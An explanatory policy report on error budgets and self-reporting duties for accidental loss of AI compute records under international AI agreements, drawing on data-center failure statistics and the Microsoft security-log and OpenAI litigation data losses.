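# Error budgets and self-reporting duties for accidental loss of AI compute records

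## Compute records, how they are lost, and why the loss is ambiguous

A compute record is a stored trace of what AI hardware did. In a data center, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips) logs which machines ran each job and for how long. Engineers training a model save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned so far), so that they can resume training after a crash instead of starting over. Monitoring devices can also copy the traffic between machines. Operators use much of this data themselves, for example for debugging and recovery.

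Under an agreement that limits AI development, these records would serve as evidence. The same chips can serve customers or train a new model, so an inspector who visits later can't tell from the hardware whether anyone broke a limit on training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe an alternative they call "compute accounting". The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and outsiders check it. The operator then shows that, after the recorded uses are subtracted, too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

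Other checks need more than a registry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators declare model weights, training and usage data, training code and intermediate results. Trusted chips would then rerun random segments of the work to check whether the results roughly match. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes logging training data so that, if an agreement restricted training on AI-written text, inspectors could run detectors over the log. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that five include reporting compute use and three include rerunning declared work.

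All of this assumes that the records still exist when somebody asks for them, but some will have been lost. Compute accounting subtracts the chip-hours that records explain from the total, so every missing record adds to the unexplained chip-hours, whatever the reason it went missing. An agreement therefore needs to settle in advance how much loss is normal and what happens when an operator reports a loss before anyone asks.

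### How records go missing by accident

An accidental loss is the unintended destruction, corruption or non-capture of a required record. Hardware failure is the obvious cause. Disks fail, and a server that crashes can lose any log entries it had not yet written to disk. A second copy helps, unless both copies were behind the same faulty controller. The logging machine can also fail while the AI chips keep running, in which case the record is never created and a backup cannot restore it.

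Records can be lost during migration, which means moving them from one system to another or replacing the software that writes them. For example, a conversion script may skip files in an old format, or someone may switch off the old store before the copying has finished. According to the *Introduction* to Google's handbook on running large services, roughly 70% of the company's outages come from changes to a live system. That figure covers outages rather than lost records, but the mechanism is presumably similar, since systems often break when people change them.

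Routine log rotation deletes records deliberately. Logs grow without limit, so operators set software to close the current file at a certain age or size, start a new one and delete the oldest. Whether the deletion is innocent depends on the agreement's retention period, the time for which operators must keep a record. If that period is a year, deleting a log after thirteen months is not a loss, since the agreement no longer required it. Deleting it after ninety days is an accidental loss and a careless breach if an engineer left a factory setting in place, but it is concealment if someone shortened the schedule just after a forbidden training run. The missing file looks the same in both cases.

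Storage cost is a weak reason for operators to delete records early. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it with a large model. Confidentiality is a better reason, since the data may include medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies offer customers an option under which they retain nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, storing the data for perhaps days, especially where no discrepancies turn up. A period that short leaves less data to lose, but it also gives inspectors very little time to request it.

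An operator may also not know that records are missing. Google expects no one to read its logs unless something else prompts them to. A gap can therefore go unnoticed for months until someone looks for the missing file, and under an agreement that person may well be an inspector.

### The error budget

An error budget sets how much failure is acceptable in a system that is expected to fail sometimes. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, Google's method for running its own services, which *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) explains for outsiders. The company picks a target below 100%, and the budget is 100% minus the target. A service with a target of 99.9% may be down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

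An error budget can also be measured in failed requests instead of minutes. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% success target, and so may fail 250 of them. The chapter extends the method to batch jobs that succeed or fail record by record. This version applies most easily to compute records. In an AI agreement, the error budget would be the amount of record loss that the parties agree in advance to treat as normal, and any loss above that amount would start an inquiry.

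Google does not aim for 100% reliability because its users could not tell the difference; their own phones and internet connections fail far more often than the service does. The budget also resolved a dispute between developers, who wanted to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who wanted nothing to break. Before, the balance could depend on who negotiated better. With a budget, the two teams agree on a figure each quarter and a monitoring system counts failures against it. Releases continue while some of the budget remains and stop if it runs out.

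Much of the reasoning behind error budgets fails when the customer is replaced by a rival state inspecting the records. A customer mostly minds how many requests fail. An inspector also cares a great deal which records are missing, since a state with something to hide would lose exactly the ones that matter. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, a budget of 0.1% of chip-hours allows 7,200 unexplained chip-hours over a 30-day month. That could be ten chips running unlogged all month or the entire cluster running unlogged for about 43 minutes. Google makes a similar point about its own services, where a constant trickle of errors and one full outage can add up to the same total with very different effects. Unlike Google, though, a state might choose when its records go missing in order to hide something.

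Google's teams may also spend the budget "on anything we want", and ideally they use it up on risky launches. Under a treaty, that kind of deliberate spending is the offence, because the allowance is supposed to cover only accidents. A percentage limit alone cannot enforce this, since a state could stay under 0.1% every month and use the whole allowance for deliberate deletions. Baker and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a party builds a significant violation out of several ambiguous ones, and they suggest partial penalties to deter it. Google's scheme also relies on somebody having the authority to halt releases, and nobody has comparable authority over two rival governments.

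An error budget of zero would not solve the inspectors' problem. Every disk failure would count as a violation, so honest operators would constantly be accused, and inspectors would presumably learn to dismiss the accusations without investigating.

### Counting missing records without reading them

An error budget works only if the verifier (the body that checks compliance) can count the missing records. Operators have strong reasons not to let the verifier read their files, which hold model weights and customers' data. Commitments avoid the need to read them. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of a record, which the verifier receives when the record is made and keeps. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a mathematical procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character of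 the file gives a very different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or build a second file that gives the same string.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes such a system for all data entering or leaving an AI data center. Devices on the cables hash the data and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the data center stores the data itself for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility that runs the checks without showing the contents to the verifier.

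A verifier with a million hashes on file thus knows that a million blocks of data should exist. If the operator can produce matching data for only 999,200 of them, the verifier learns, without reading any of the data, that the other 800 are missing or damaged.

The verifier also does not have to ask for every record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of hitting at least one of them. The same calculation applies to missing records. An honest operator that only just meets a 99.9% target has lost 0.1% of its records, so the same inspection will almost always find at least one missing record, and about three on average. A single gap therefore cannot by itself be grounds for an accusation.

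If a logging device fails before it computes a hash, no commitment appears on the verifier's list, so that kind of loss needs another check, such as comparing the declared work with the power the chips drew. A matching hash also does not prove that the log was accurate, only that nobody has altered it since it was hashed. The technology is still at an early stage. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that records hashes during training so that a verifier can detect altered files later, but it handles only fairly simple training jobs on images and tables. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet validated their design empirically.

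### What a gap is worth as evidence

Commitments let a verifier know that a particular record is missing, but not why. Whether a disk failed or the operator deliberately wiped it, the operator cannot produce the file and will say the disk failed. Baker and colleagues discuss such ambiguous findings, including anomalies with legitimate explanations, and list what a verifier could do about them. The mildest step is to request clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and, in extreme cases, a demand that the operator switch off some of its computing clusters.

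How far up that ladder to go depends on how strongly the gap points to cheating. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the party cheated than if it complied. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B,

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the party cheated) ÷ P(evidence | the party complied)

A ratio of one means that the gap is equally probable whether the party cheated or complied, so it should not change the inspector's opinion. The further the ratio is above one, the more strongly the gap suggests cheating, while a ratio below one suggests compliance. The probability that the party cheated depends on both the ratio and how much reason for suspicion there was beforehand. If the party has an excellent record, accident may still be more likely than cheating even when the ratio is fairly high.

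An error budget helps the parties estimate the denominator of the fraction. Once they know how often honest operators lose records, they can say how probable a gap of a given size is under compliance. The numerator, the probability of the same gap under cheating, is much harder to estimate because it requires a guess about how a cheater would behave. Cheaters also adapt, so a state that knows small, scattered losses attract no attention will try to lose records in that pattern.

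An agreement can help make missing records easier to interpret by requiring operators to report losses promptly. A missing record is a reported loss if its keeper disclosed it before inspectors asked for it, and a discovered gap if inspectors found it before its keeper disclosed it. Under such a duty, an honest operator has little reason to delay reporting a loss, but a cheater who has deleted one record among millions may well keep quiet and hope that the random sample misses it. If that is right, a discovered gap should carry a higher likelihood ratio for cheating than a reported loss. Nuclear safeguards already include a similar duty, under which a state must send the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a special report when nuclear material may have gone missing. One proposed verification system for AI compute writes a permitted fault rate into its design.

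The argument has two weaknesses. First, honest operators also stay silent about losses they have not noticed, which may happen often because operators rarely read their logs. Regularly checking stored files against their hashes would help, and would make later silence harder to excuse. Second, if reporting a loss leads to lenient treatment, a cheater has every reason to file a prompt report with a plausible account of disk failure. Greater leniency therefore makes a report weaker evidence of innocence.

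No AI agreement in force appears to contain a rule on keeping compute records or reporting their loss. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but this is not the same as a duty to keep records. Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The detailed schemes remain proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors verify that permitted training uses only approved methods, but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. Shih, Song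 and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both countries could accept still need research and testing.

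## Measured rates of hardware failure and data loss in large data centers

To set an error budget, the parties need to know roughly how often honest operators lose records. The best public figures count hardware failures, not lost records. They are a useful start, but a data center can lose millions of records even when no disk has failed, and a failed disk doesn't always mean lost records.

### Disks

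Backblaze, an American cloud storage company, has published failure rates for its hard drives since 2013. Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, counts 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026, an annualized rate of 1.73%. The company calculates this rate by dividing the number of failures by the drives' combined time in service, about 86,400 years (31.6 million days).

The drive failure rate varies considerably from quarter to quarter. Backblaze (2025) reported 1.55% for the third quarter of 2025, on 328,348 drives. Backblaze's year-end report (2026) gave 1.13% for the fourth quarter, and its next quarterly report (2026) gave 1.24% for the first quarter of 2026. Each quarter had roughly a thousand failures or more, so chance alone would rarely shift the rate by more than about 6% of its value. The rate rose by half in six months, so something about the fleet must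 have changed. Aging is part of the explanation. One group of about 9,700 drives, now seven years old on average, had 95 failures in the first quarter and 180 in the second.

Failure rates also vary widely between drive models. In Doyle's figures, three models had no failures, while a group of 965 Seagate drives, on average more than eight years old, failed at an annualized rate of 9.33%. Age does not explain all of this variation, since a newer Seagate model failed at 3.3% after only a year in service. An honest operator that happened to buy a bad model could therefore exceed an allowance based on the fleet average.

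Backblaze's software lists the drives present each day and counts a drive as failed if it disappears from the list and does not return before the quarter ends. A drive that dies on its first day never gets onto the list, and Backblaze says it has probably undercounted such failures. A count of compute records would similarly miss any record that nobody created.

### AI chips and training runs

Training runs break down far more often than single disks do, because one fault can stop a job spread across thousands of chips. *Mycroft* (2025) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days during Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, or about one every three hours. *GPUAlert* (2026) cites a later study of Meta's clusters that covered about 150 million hours of work by GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). In that study, jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before the first failure. *Adaptive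 Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes what appears to be the same data as eleven months of records from two clusters.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link fails once in five years. Five years is 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure should come after about 26 minutes.

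Failure rates in real clusters don't rise in strict proportion to the number of GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, cites a projection from Meta's clusters that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. Dividing the 7.9 hours above by the 128-fold increase in GPUs gives less than four minutes. An inspector who scaled up one cluster's failure rate to estimate a larger cluster's could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

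Failure rates also change as engineers gain experience with the hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD chips to an all-Nvidia fleet, the rate of training failures rose to a peak and then fell by more than half. The monitoring data from the AMD chips was also less complete at first. New hardware may therefore fail more often just when operators are worst at recording what it does, and a budget based on mature equipment would be too strict for the first months.

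Published failure counts depend on what the monitoring can detect. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures during training on 504 GPUs, covers only faults that show up in the GPUs' own error codes. Detecting other kinds would have required separate monitoring.

These figures measure interrupted work, and most interruptions probably destroy few records beyond the last unsaved log entries. But the work before each crash still used chip-hours, so compute accounting needs a record of it, and a cluster that crashes several times a day will have many incomplete records. An agreement would have to specify how operators should log interrupted jobs, or inspectors will find many gaps.

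The agreement would also have to specify which checkpoints count as required records. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives about 155 checkpoints a day for a cluster of 16,000 AI chips and 967 a day for one of 100,000. Operators are unlikely to keep all of these for a year, and without a rule on which ones they may delete, routine deletion would look like destruction of evidence.

### Silent corruption

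Hardware sometimes stores or computes a wrong value without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* summarizes two of the best-known measurements for stored data, both old. In 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes (97 million gigabytes) to 3,000 machines over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, roughly one byte in a billion. A 2008 study of 1.53 million disk drives at the storage company NetApp ran for 41 months and found more than 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum (a short code for detecting changes). The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which software found only by rereading the disks to look for errors.

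For compute records, the number of errors matters more than the number of bad bytes, because one wrong byte makes a record fail its hash check. CERN found 500 errors. If the 97 petabytes had consisted of one-gigabyte records and each error had hit a different one, CERN would have lost 500 of 97 million records, or about five in a million. The hardware is no longer in use, so this rate is only a rough guide to the scale, but it is far below a budget of 0.1%.

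AI chips can also silently corrupt data, so a record can be wrong before anyone hashes it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta found silent corruption in about one machine in 1,000, and that operators of large training runs should expect such an event every week or two. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours among AI chips already known to be defective, or about one every 45 days per chip. These errors do not delete records, but they could cause an innocent mismatch when inspectors rerun a piece of declared training, so the rerun check needs its own allowance.

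### From a failed disk to a lost record

Large operators keep several copies of their data, or spread it over many disks with enough redundancy to rebuild a failed disk's contents, so a drive failure need not cause data loss. Backblaze had 1,030 drive failures in the first quarter of 2026 but says its software largely prevents data loss.

Suppose an operator keeps one million records on disks that fail at a rate of 1% a year, and a failed disk loses everything on it. With a single copy of each record, the operator should expect to lose 10,000 records a year.

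Now suppose that it keeps three copies of each record on separate disks and replaces a failed disk, with its contents, within one day. A record disappears only if all three copies are down at the same time. The chance that a particular disk is down at any given moment is 1% × 1/365, or about 0.000027. For a record to be lost, two of its disks must be down already when the third one fails. Any of the three could be the last to fail, so

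yearly chance of losing a record ≈ 3 × 0.01 × (0.01 × 1/365)² ≈ 0.00000000002

For a million records, that is one lost record every 44,000 years or so. The same method gives the expected yearly losses for other arrangements:

| Copies of each record | Records lost per million, one-day repair | Records lost per million, one-week repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

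Slow repairs can cause more data loss than a high drive failure rate. If all three copies sat on the Seagate drives that failed at 9.33%, the risk would be about 800 times higher, because the rate enters the calculation three times, but the operator would still wait more than 50 years to lose one record. Repair time starts when a copy fails, whether or not anyone notices. If each failed copy went unrepaired for a year, the expected loss with three copies would be about three records per million.

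The calculation multiplies the three probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If they are, then on these numbers a competent operator should lose almost nothing to disk failure, and an error budget for it could be close to zero.

### When all the copies go at once

Suppose that something destroys all three copies of every record once in 1,000 years on average. The expected loss is then 1,000 records per million per year, about 44 million times the figure for independent disk failures. That average is misleading, because an operator with a million records would lose none in almost every year and all of them in a single year. Loss of many records together from a single cause is called clustered loss.

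Drives of the same model can share faults. Backblaze found two mechanical faults in one model, one affecting how the drives wrote data and the other affecting drives that had been switched off and on again. Not every drive had a fault, and for a long time the failure rate looked acceptable. Backblaze reduced the risk by restarting the machines less often. An operator that kept three copies of a record on such drives might lose all three after one power cut.

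Software can destroy data on healthy disks. In December 2021, a script on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted users' research files for nearly two days. The university first estimated the loss at nearly 100 terabytes, then corrected it to about 77 terabytes, or 34 million files (*Data loss in storage*, 2021). The files belonged to 14 research groups, and the university could not restore those of four groups because it had no backup.

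The script was meant to delete log files older than ten days, according to a letter from the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that the technology news site The Stack translated. HPE's engineers had renamed a variable to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The computer switched to the new version partway through, found no value for the renamed variable, and deleted files from the main research storage instead of the log folder. Operators would presumably use similar scripts to rotate compute records, and extra copies help only if the script has no permission to delete them.

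A fire can destroy every copy of a record kept in the same building. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while contractors were moving lithium-ion batteries. It destroyed G-Drive, the cloud storage where 125,000 officials kept working files. About 858 terabytes were lost, according to the Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* (2025). An official said the ministry had made no backup because G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The ministry believed final reports survived in a separate system.

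Losses from the other systems at first seemed small, because TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (2025) reported that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The government restored all 709 affected systems within 95 days, according to the Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* (2025), but it did not recover G-Drive's old files.

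Kim (2026), in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재…”*, a Korean newspaper report on a state audit published in September 2026, writes that 237 of the 709 systems kept the original data and the backup in the same server room, and that the fire destroyed both. Not all of that data can have been lost permanently, since the systems were running again by the end of 2025. Still, all 237 would have complied with a rule that required only two copies. The auditors also found that the data center had left G-Drive and a fire-service database out of its backups because the data was bulky and unstructured. Operators will be tempted to make the same exception for captured network traffic, which is also bulky.

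### Which rates an agreement could use

The parties could write a rate for independent disk failures into the agreement, because the population of drives is large, Backblaze publishes failure figures every quarter, and an operator could report its own failures in the same format. They would have to revise the rate regularly and allow for the model and age of the drives. They could also set a rate for corruption of stored data once somebody repeats the CERN and NetApp measurements on current hardware. With three copies and prompt repair, however, neither cause should lose many records, so both matter less than the causes that are harder to measure.

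Data losses from fires and faulty scripts do not give a usable rate. Kyoto University's notice does not state how many files the storage held, so outsiders cannot convert the 34 million lost files into a percentage. A percentage from one incident at one university would not help much in estimating how often such incidents happen elsewhere. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster strikes a site less than once in 1,000 years, the parties would need about 3,000 combined years of operation without one, for instance 300 similar data centers over ten years. A single change in how operators manage their software could make the result obsolete.

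Instead of setting a rate for such causes, an agreement could require the operator to keep copies separate, for example by storing them in different buildings and keeping at least one that its routine scripts cannot delete. If all the copies were lost anyway, inspectors would treat the loss as one event with one cause to investigate, rather than as 34 million failures.

The difficulty of that investigation depends on the cause. A fire leaves burnt batteries and witnesses, and it would be an expensive way to hide a training run. The auditors put the damage in the Korean case at 351.1 billion won, including lost data and lost working time. Faking an accident with a faulty script would be much cheaper, since an operator could write a bug like the one in Kyoto on purpose. To investigate, inspectors would need the old and new versions of the script and a trustworthy record of who installed them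 and when.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the loss rate for logs themselves. The studies above count broken disks, interrupted jobs and corrupted data. None measures how many log entries machines failed to produce or send, how many were lost on the way to storage, or how many disappeared when an operator moved to a new system. Durability promises would not provide this rate, because they cover only data that has already arrived. Microsoft's loss of customers' security logs in 2024, for instance, began in the software that collected the logs, so disk statistics could not have predicted it.

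Network faults might account for a substantial part of the missing figure. *MCCL* cites measurements in which partial failures caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A failure that stopped a site from capturing any traffic for that long would last for 0.17% of a 30-day month, more than the 0.1% allowed under a 99.9% target. However, the measurements concern slow training jobs, and logging devices may not fail in the same way.

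Operators could measure most of this fairly cheaply. If each machine numbered its log entries, a missing number would reveal a missing entry. Operators could also plant test records, try to retrieve them months later, and record how long they took to notice each loss. A year of such data would be especially valuable from data centers that no agreement yet covers, since their operators would have no forbidden training to hide from inspectors.

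## Two accidental losses: Microsoft's security logs and OpenAI's litigation data

Nobody has published a general loss rate for logs, but some individual losses are public. In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of the security logs it collects for its cloud customers, and it told many of them. Two months later OpenAI's engineers erased files belonging to newspapers that were suing the company, and the newspapers told the court. Both losses look accidental, and the main difference is who reported them. The two incidents show what outsiders can and can't check after a loss, but not how disclosure usually affects whether a company is believed, especially as Microsoft's customers had no lawsuit to win.

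### Microsoft's security logs

A security log lists events such as sign-ins, so that a company can spot an intruder or work out later what the intruder did. In 2023, state-linked hackers took more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department through Microsoft's email service. According to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, federal officials discovered the attack by reviewing their logs and then told Microsoft.

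Microsoft explained the 2024 failure in a preliminary post-incident review, and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the technical part at length. A small program called a monitoring agent collected log entries, saved them in a local cache and uploaded them to a central logging platform. Engineers changed the logging service to address a limit. After the change, the service sometimes gave an agent several new upload addresses in quick succession while the agent was still sending data to the first one. This exposed an unrelated fault in the agent. Parts of its upload component deadlocked, each waiting for another, and uploading gradually stopped. The rest of the agent kept collecting entries and saving them to the cache.

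At first, a stuck agent lost nothing, because it would upload everything in its cache if it restarted. But the cache had a fixed size, and once it was full the agent overwrote the oldest entries. If a cache holds two days of entries and the agent stays stuck for five days, the first three days are lost and the last two arrive late. A machine that writes entries twice as fast fills the same cache in one day, so it loses four days.

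The busiest machines therefore lose the most records. A cluster in the middle of a large training run presumably writes more log entries than an idle one, so an innocent fault of this kind would destroy more records of the work inspectors care about. Inspectors who took that pattern as a sign of concealment would wrongly accuse an honest operator.

The loss was clustered because one software change affected at least eight services. They included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks. Customers who had set up automatic alerts in Azure Monitor may not have received them. The public accounts don't include the number of lost entries, so outsiders can't compare the loss with an error budget set as a percentage.

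Azure Trusted Signing, a service for digitally signing software, also lost some of its logs, which led Microsoft to underbill customers. The bills evidently depended on the same logs, so an auditor comparing the two might have found that they matched even though both were incomplete. Inspectors doing compute accounting could likewise miss lost records if they checked a cloud provider's scheduler logs against its invoices. A customer's own usage count would be a better check.

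### Detection and notice

The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on September 2, according to the review excerpts in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks*. Microsoft detected it on September 5. Engineers then introduced a temporary workaround while they looked for the cause, which may have delayed some customers' logs, according to Ferreira's *Multiple Services*. Microsoft eventually ended the problem by reversing a change to the service.

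Customers learned of the loss later. Stewart first reported it in the press in early October, in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, and quoted a customer notice that dated the failure from September 2 to September 19. Microsoft can't have sent that notice before September 19, two weeks after it detected the bug, though it may have sent earlier versions. The notice's dates were also incomplete, because some services kept losing data until October 3, according to the later review.

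Pareekh Jain, a consultant quoted by CSO Online, found the time Microsoft took to detect the problem worrying and said that companies should detect and fix bugs within hours or days. By Microsoft's dates, detection took only about three days, but the repair and the notice took weeks.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024) reports that Microsoft first notified customers privately, and that the review became public only later, when Ferreira, an outside expert on Microsoft's products, reposted it. The notices went through the Microsoft 365 Message Center and Azure Service Health, two channels for a customer's administrators. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had told every affected customer. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont disagreed, saying he knew of two customers that had lost data and heard nothing. Both could be sincere,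 since a company can post a notice on an administrator's page that the people who rely on the logs never open.

### The publishers' search results

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, accusing it of using the newspaper's articles without permission to train ChatGPT, and other publishers followed. To prove their claims, the publishers wanted to know which of their articles were in the training data. OpenAI set up machines on which the publishers' experts could search several hundred terabytes of text, rather than searching the data for them or handing it over. Inspectors under an AI agreement might similarly work on equipment that the inspected party controls.

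The parties were already arguing about the arrangement before any files disappeared. In a joint letter to the court dated November 1, 2024, The New York Times and Daily News complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of searching. They said they had spent 27 person-days finding millions of their works, and they asked the judge to order OpenAI to identify every work it had used. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had apparently overwhelmed the file system with badly formed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the machine's resources properly. It also objected that the publishers were in effect demanding almost 500 million separate admissions.

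According to a second letter from the publishers to the court, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, on November 14 OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results that the publishers had stored on one of two dedicated machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or the file names. The publishers wrote that without these they could not use the results to determine where OpenAI had used their articles in building its models, and that their experts and lawyers had to redo a week of work. They also wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional.

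OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed the Times for the technical problem that led to the loss, according to the news aggregator Best of AI's summary of an Ars Technica report. Neither side claimed that anyone had erased the files on purpose, but they disagreed over whose mistake it was, much as they had two weeks earlier over the disruptions.

The publishers reported losing only their own notes on the training data, not the data itself, so they could run the searches again. The loss still shows the risk of letting inspectors keep their only copy of their findings on the inspected party's machine. A neutral third party could hold an encrypted backup, which would protect the findings without letting the inspectors take confidential data away.

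The court does not appear to have ruled on the erasure, so the cause remains unsettled. Before the erasure, the publishers had asked for an order making OpenAI identify their works, and they cited the loss when they asked again. In July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence from its training data and ChatGPT's output logs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of a Times article, quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search that data. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the litigation. The lawyer is alleging concealment, which the publishers had not alleged about the erased files in 2024.

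### The deleted book datasets

OpenAI's earlier deletion of two book datasets was deliberate. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted them in mid-2022, before any author had sued. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a federal court ruling, traces how the company's explanation changed. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In June 2025 OpenAI replaced that letter with a version that left out the reason, and it later maintained that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered every reason. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up this protection. Wang also noted, in a passage quoted by ArcaMax, that OpenAI says it has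 never deleted any other training datasets. At a hearing in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein said of the company's changing position that "it's not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Stein nevertheless overturned Wang's ruling three weeks later, because the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice. He also upheld Wang's finding that the authors had not alleged enough facts to support their claim of spoliation, the improper destruction of evidence.

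### What outsiders could check

A Microsoft customer that kept its own list of sign-ins could compare it with Microsoft's logs and find the missing entries. But it could not examine the agents, the caches or the software change, so it had to trust Microsoft's explanation of the cause and its statement that the incident was unrelated to a security breach. That statement required a lot of trust, because an intruder would have wanted the same logs to disappear.

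Microsoft's explanation was detailed enough to test. If it is correct, each affected machine should have lost its oldest unsent entries first, and the surviving entries should have arrived late and together. Someone hiding an intrusion would more likely delete a few entries from the middle of the log. A single customer sees too little to tell the difference, but a verifier holding hashes from every machine could. The hashes would have to be sent separately from the logs, because otherwise the same deadlock would block both and the verifier would see only that some machines had stopped sending data.

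Even if inspectors confirmed the bug, they could not rule out cheating, because an operator that knew its logging was failing could run a forbidden job without leaving a record. Microsoft knew about its bug by September 5, and some services kept losing logs for another four weeks. If an AI operator reported such a failure to the verifier on the first day, the verifier could watch power use more closely while the logs were unreliable.

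The publishers could check the state of the recovered files and repeat their searches, but they could not see what OpenAI's engineers had done on November 14, because OpenAI ran the machine. A log of administrators' commands, stored where OpenAI could not change it, would probably have shown whether the engineers had made a mistake or the publishers had caused the problem.

OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both book datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. If an outsider had held a hash of each dataset from before the deletion, the authors could have checked whether the recovered copy was identical to the original.

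### Who spoke first, and who was believed

Microsoft's critics attacked how slowly it had acted and whom it had failed to tell, but in the press coverage they did not accuse it of inventing the bug. Telling customers first, explaining the failure in detail, and losing revenue from it may each have made Microsoft's account more credible, but one incident isn't enough to show which of them did.

Beaumont's complaint affects how strongly silence about a loss should count as evidence of concealment. Suppose that an operator with something to hide stays silent 90% of the time, and that an honest operator's notice fails to arrive 10% of the time. Silence is then nine times as likely if the operator is hiding something as if it is honest. If 30% of honest notices fail to arrive, silence is only three times as likely. An AI agreement could make such failures rare by naming a single recipient for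 all loss reports and requiring that recipient to confirm each one.

In the OpenAI case, the publishers described the loss to the court, and OpenAI then had to defend itself, although the publishers did not accuse it of erasing the data on purpose. It is unclear whether the publishers discovered the erasure themselves. OpenAI had recovered much of the data before they wrote their letter, so it already knew about the loss and may have told them first. If so, OpenAI did report the loss, even though the court heard about it from the publishers. An agreement should therefore record when the operator told the inspectors, regardless of who later made the loss public.

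OpenAI itself disclosed that it had deleted the book datasets, but almost two years afterwards, in a letter about what evidence it could produce for the authors' lawsuit. Under an AI agreement, a disclosure that late would not count as reporting the loss. The disclosure did little to improve OpenAI's credibility, largely because the company later withdrew the reason it had given for the deletion.

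Operators will sometimes need to correct an honest report, as Microsoft did when it extended the end date of its losses from September 19 to October 3. Punishing every correction would encourage operators to delay reporting until they were certain. Withdrawing the stated cause is more serious, and an agreement could require the operator to explain why the first account was wrong. The agreement would also need a rule on whether an operator may refuse to give any cause, because a government could invoke national security much as OpenAI invoked legal privilege.

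## A proposed AI verification system with a budgeted fault rate

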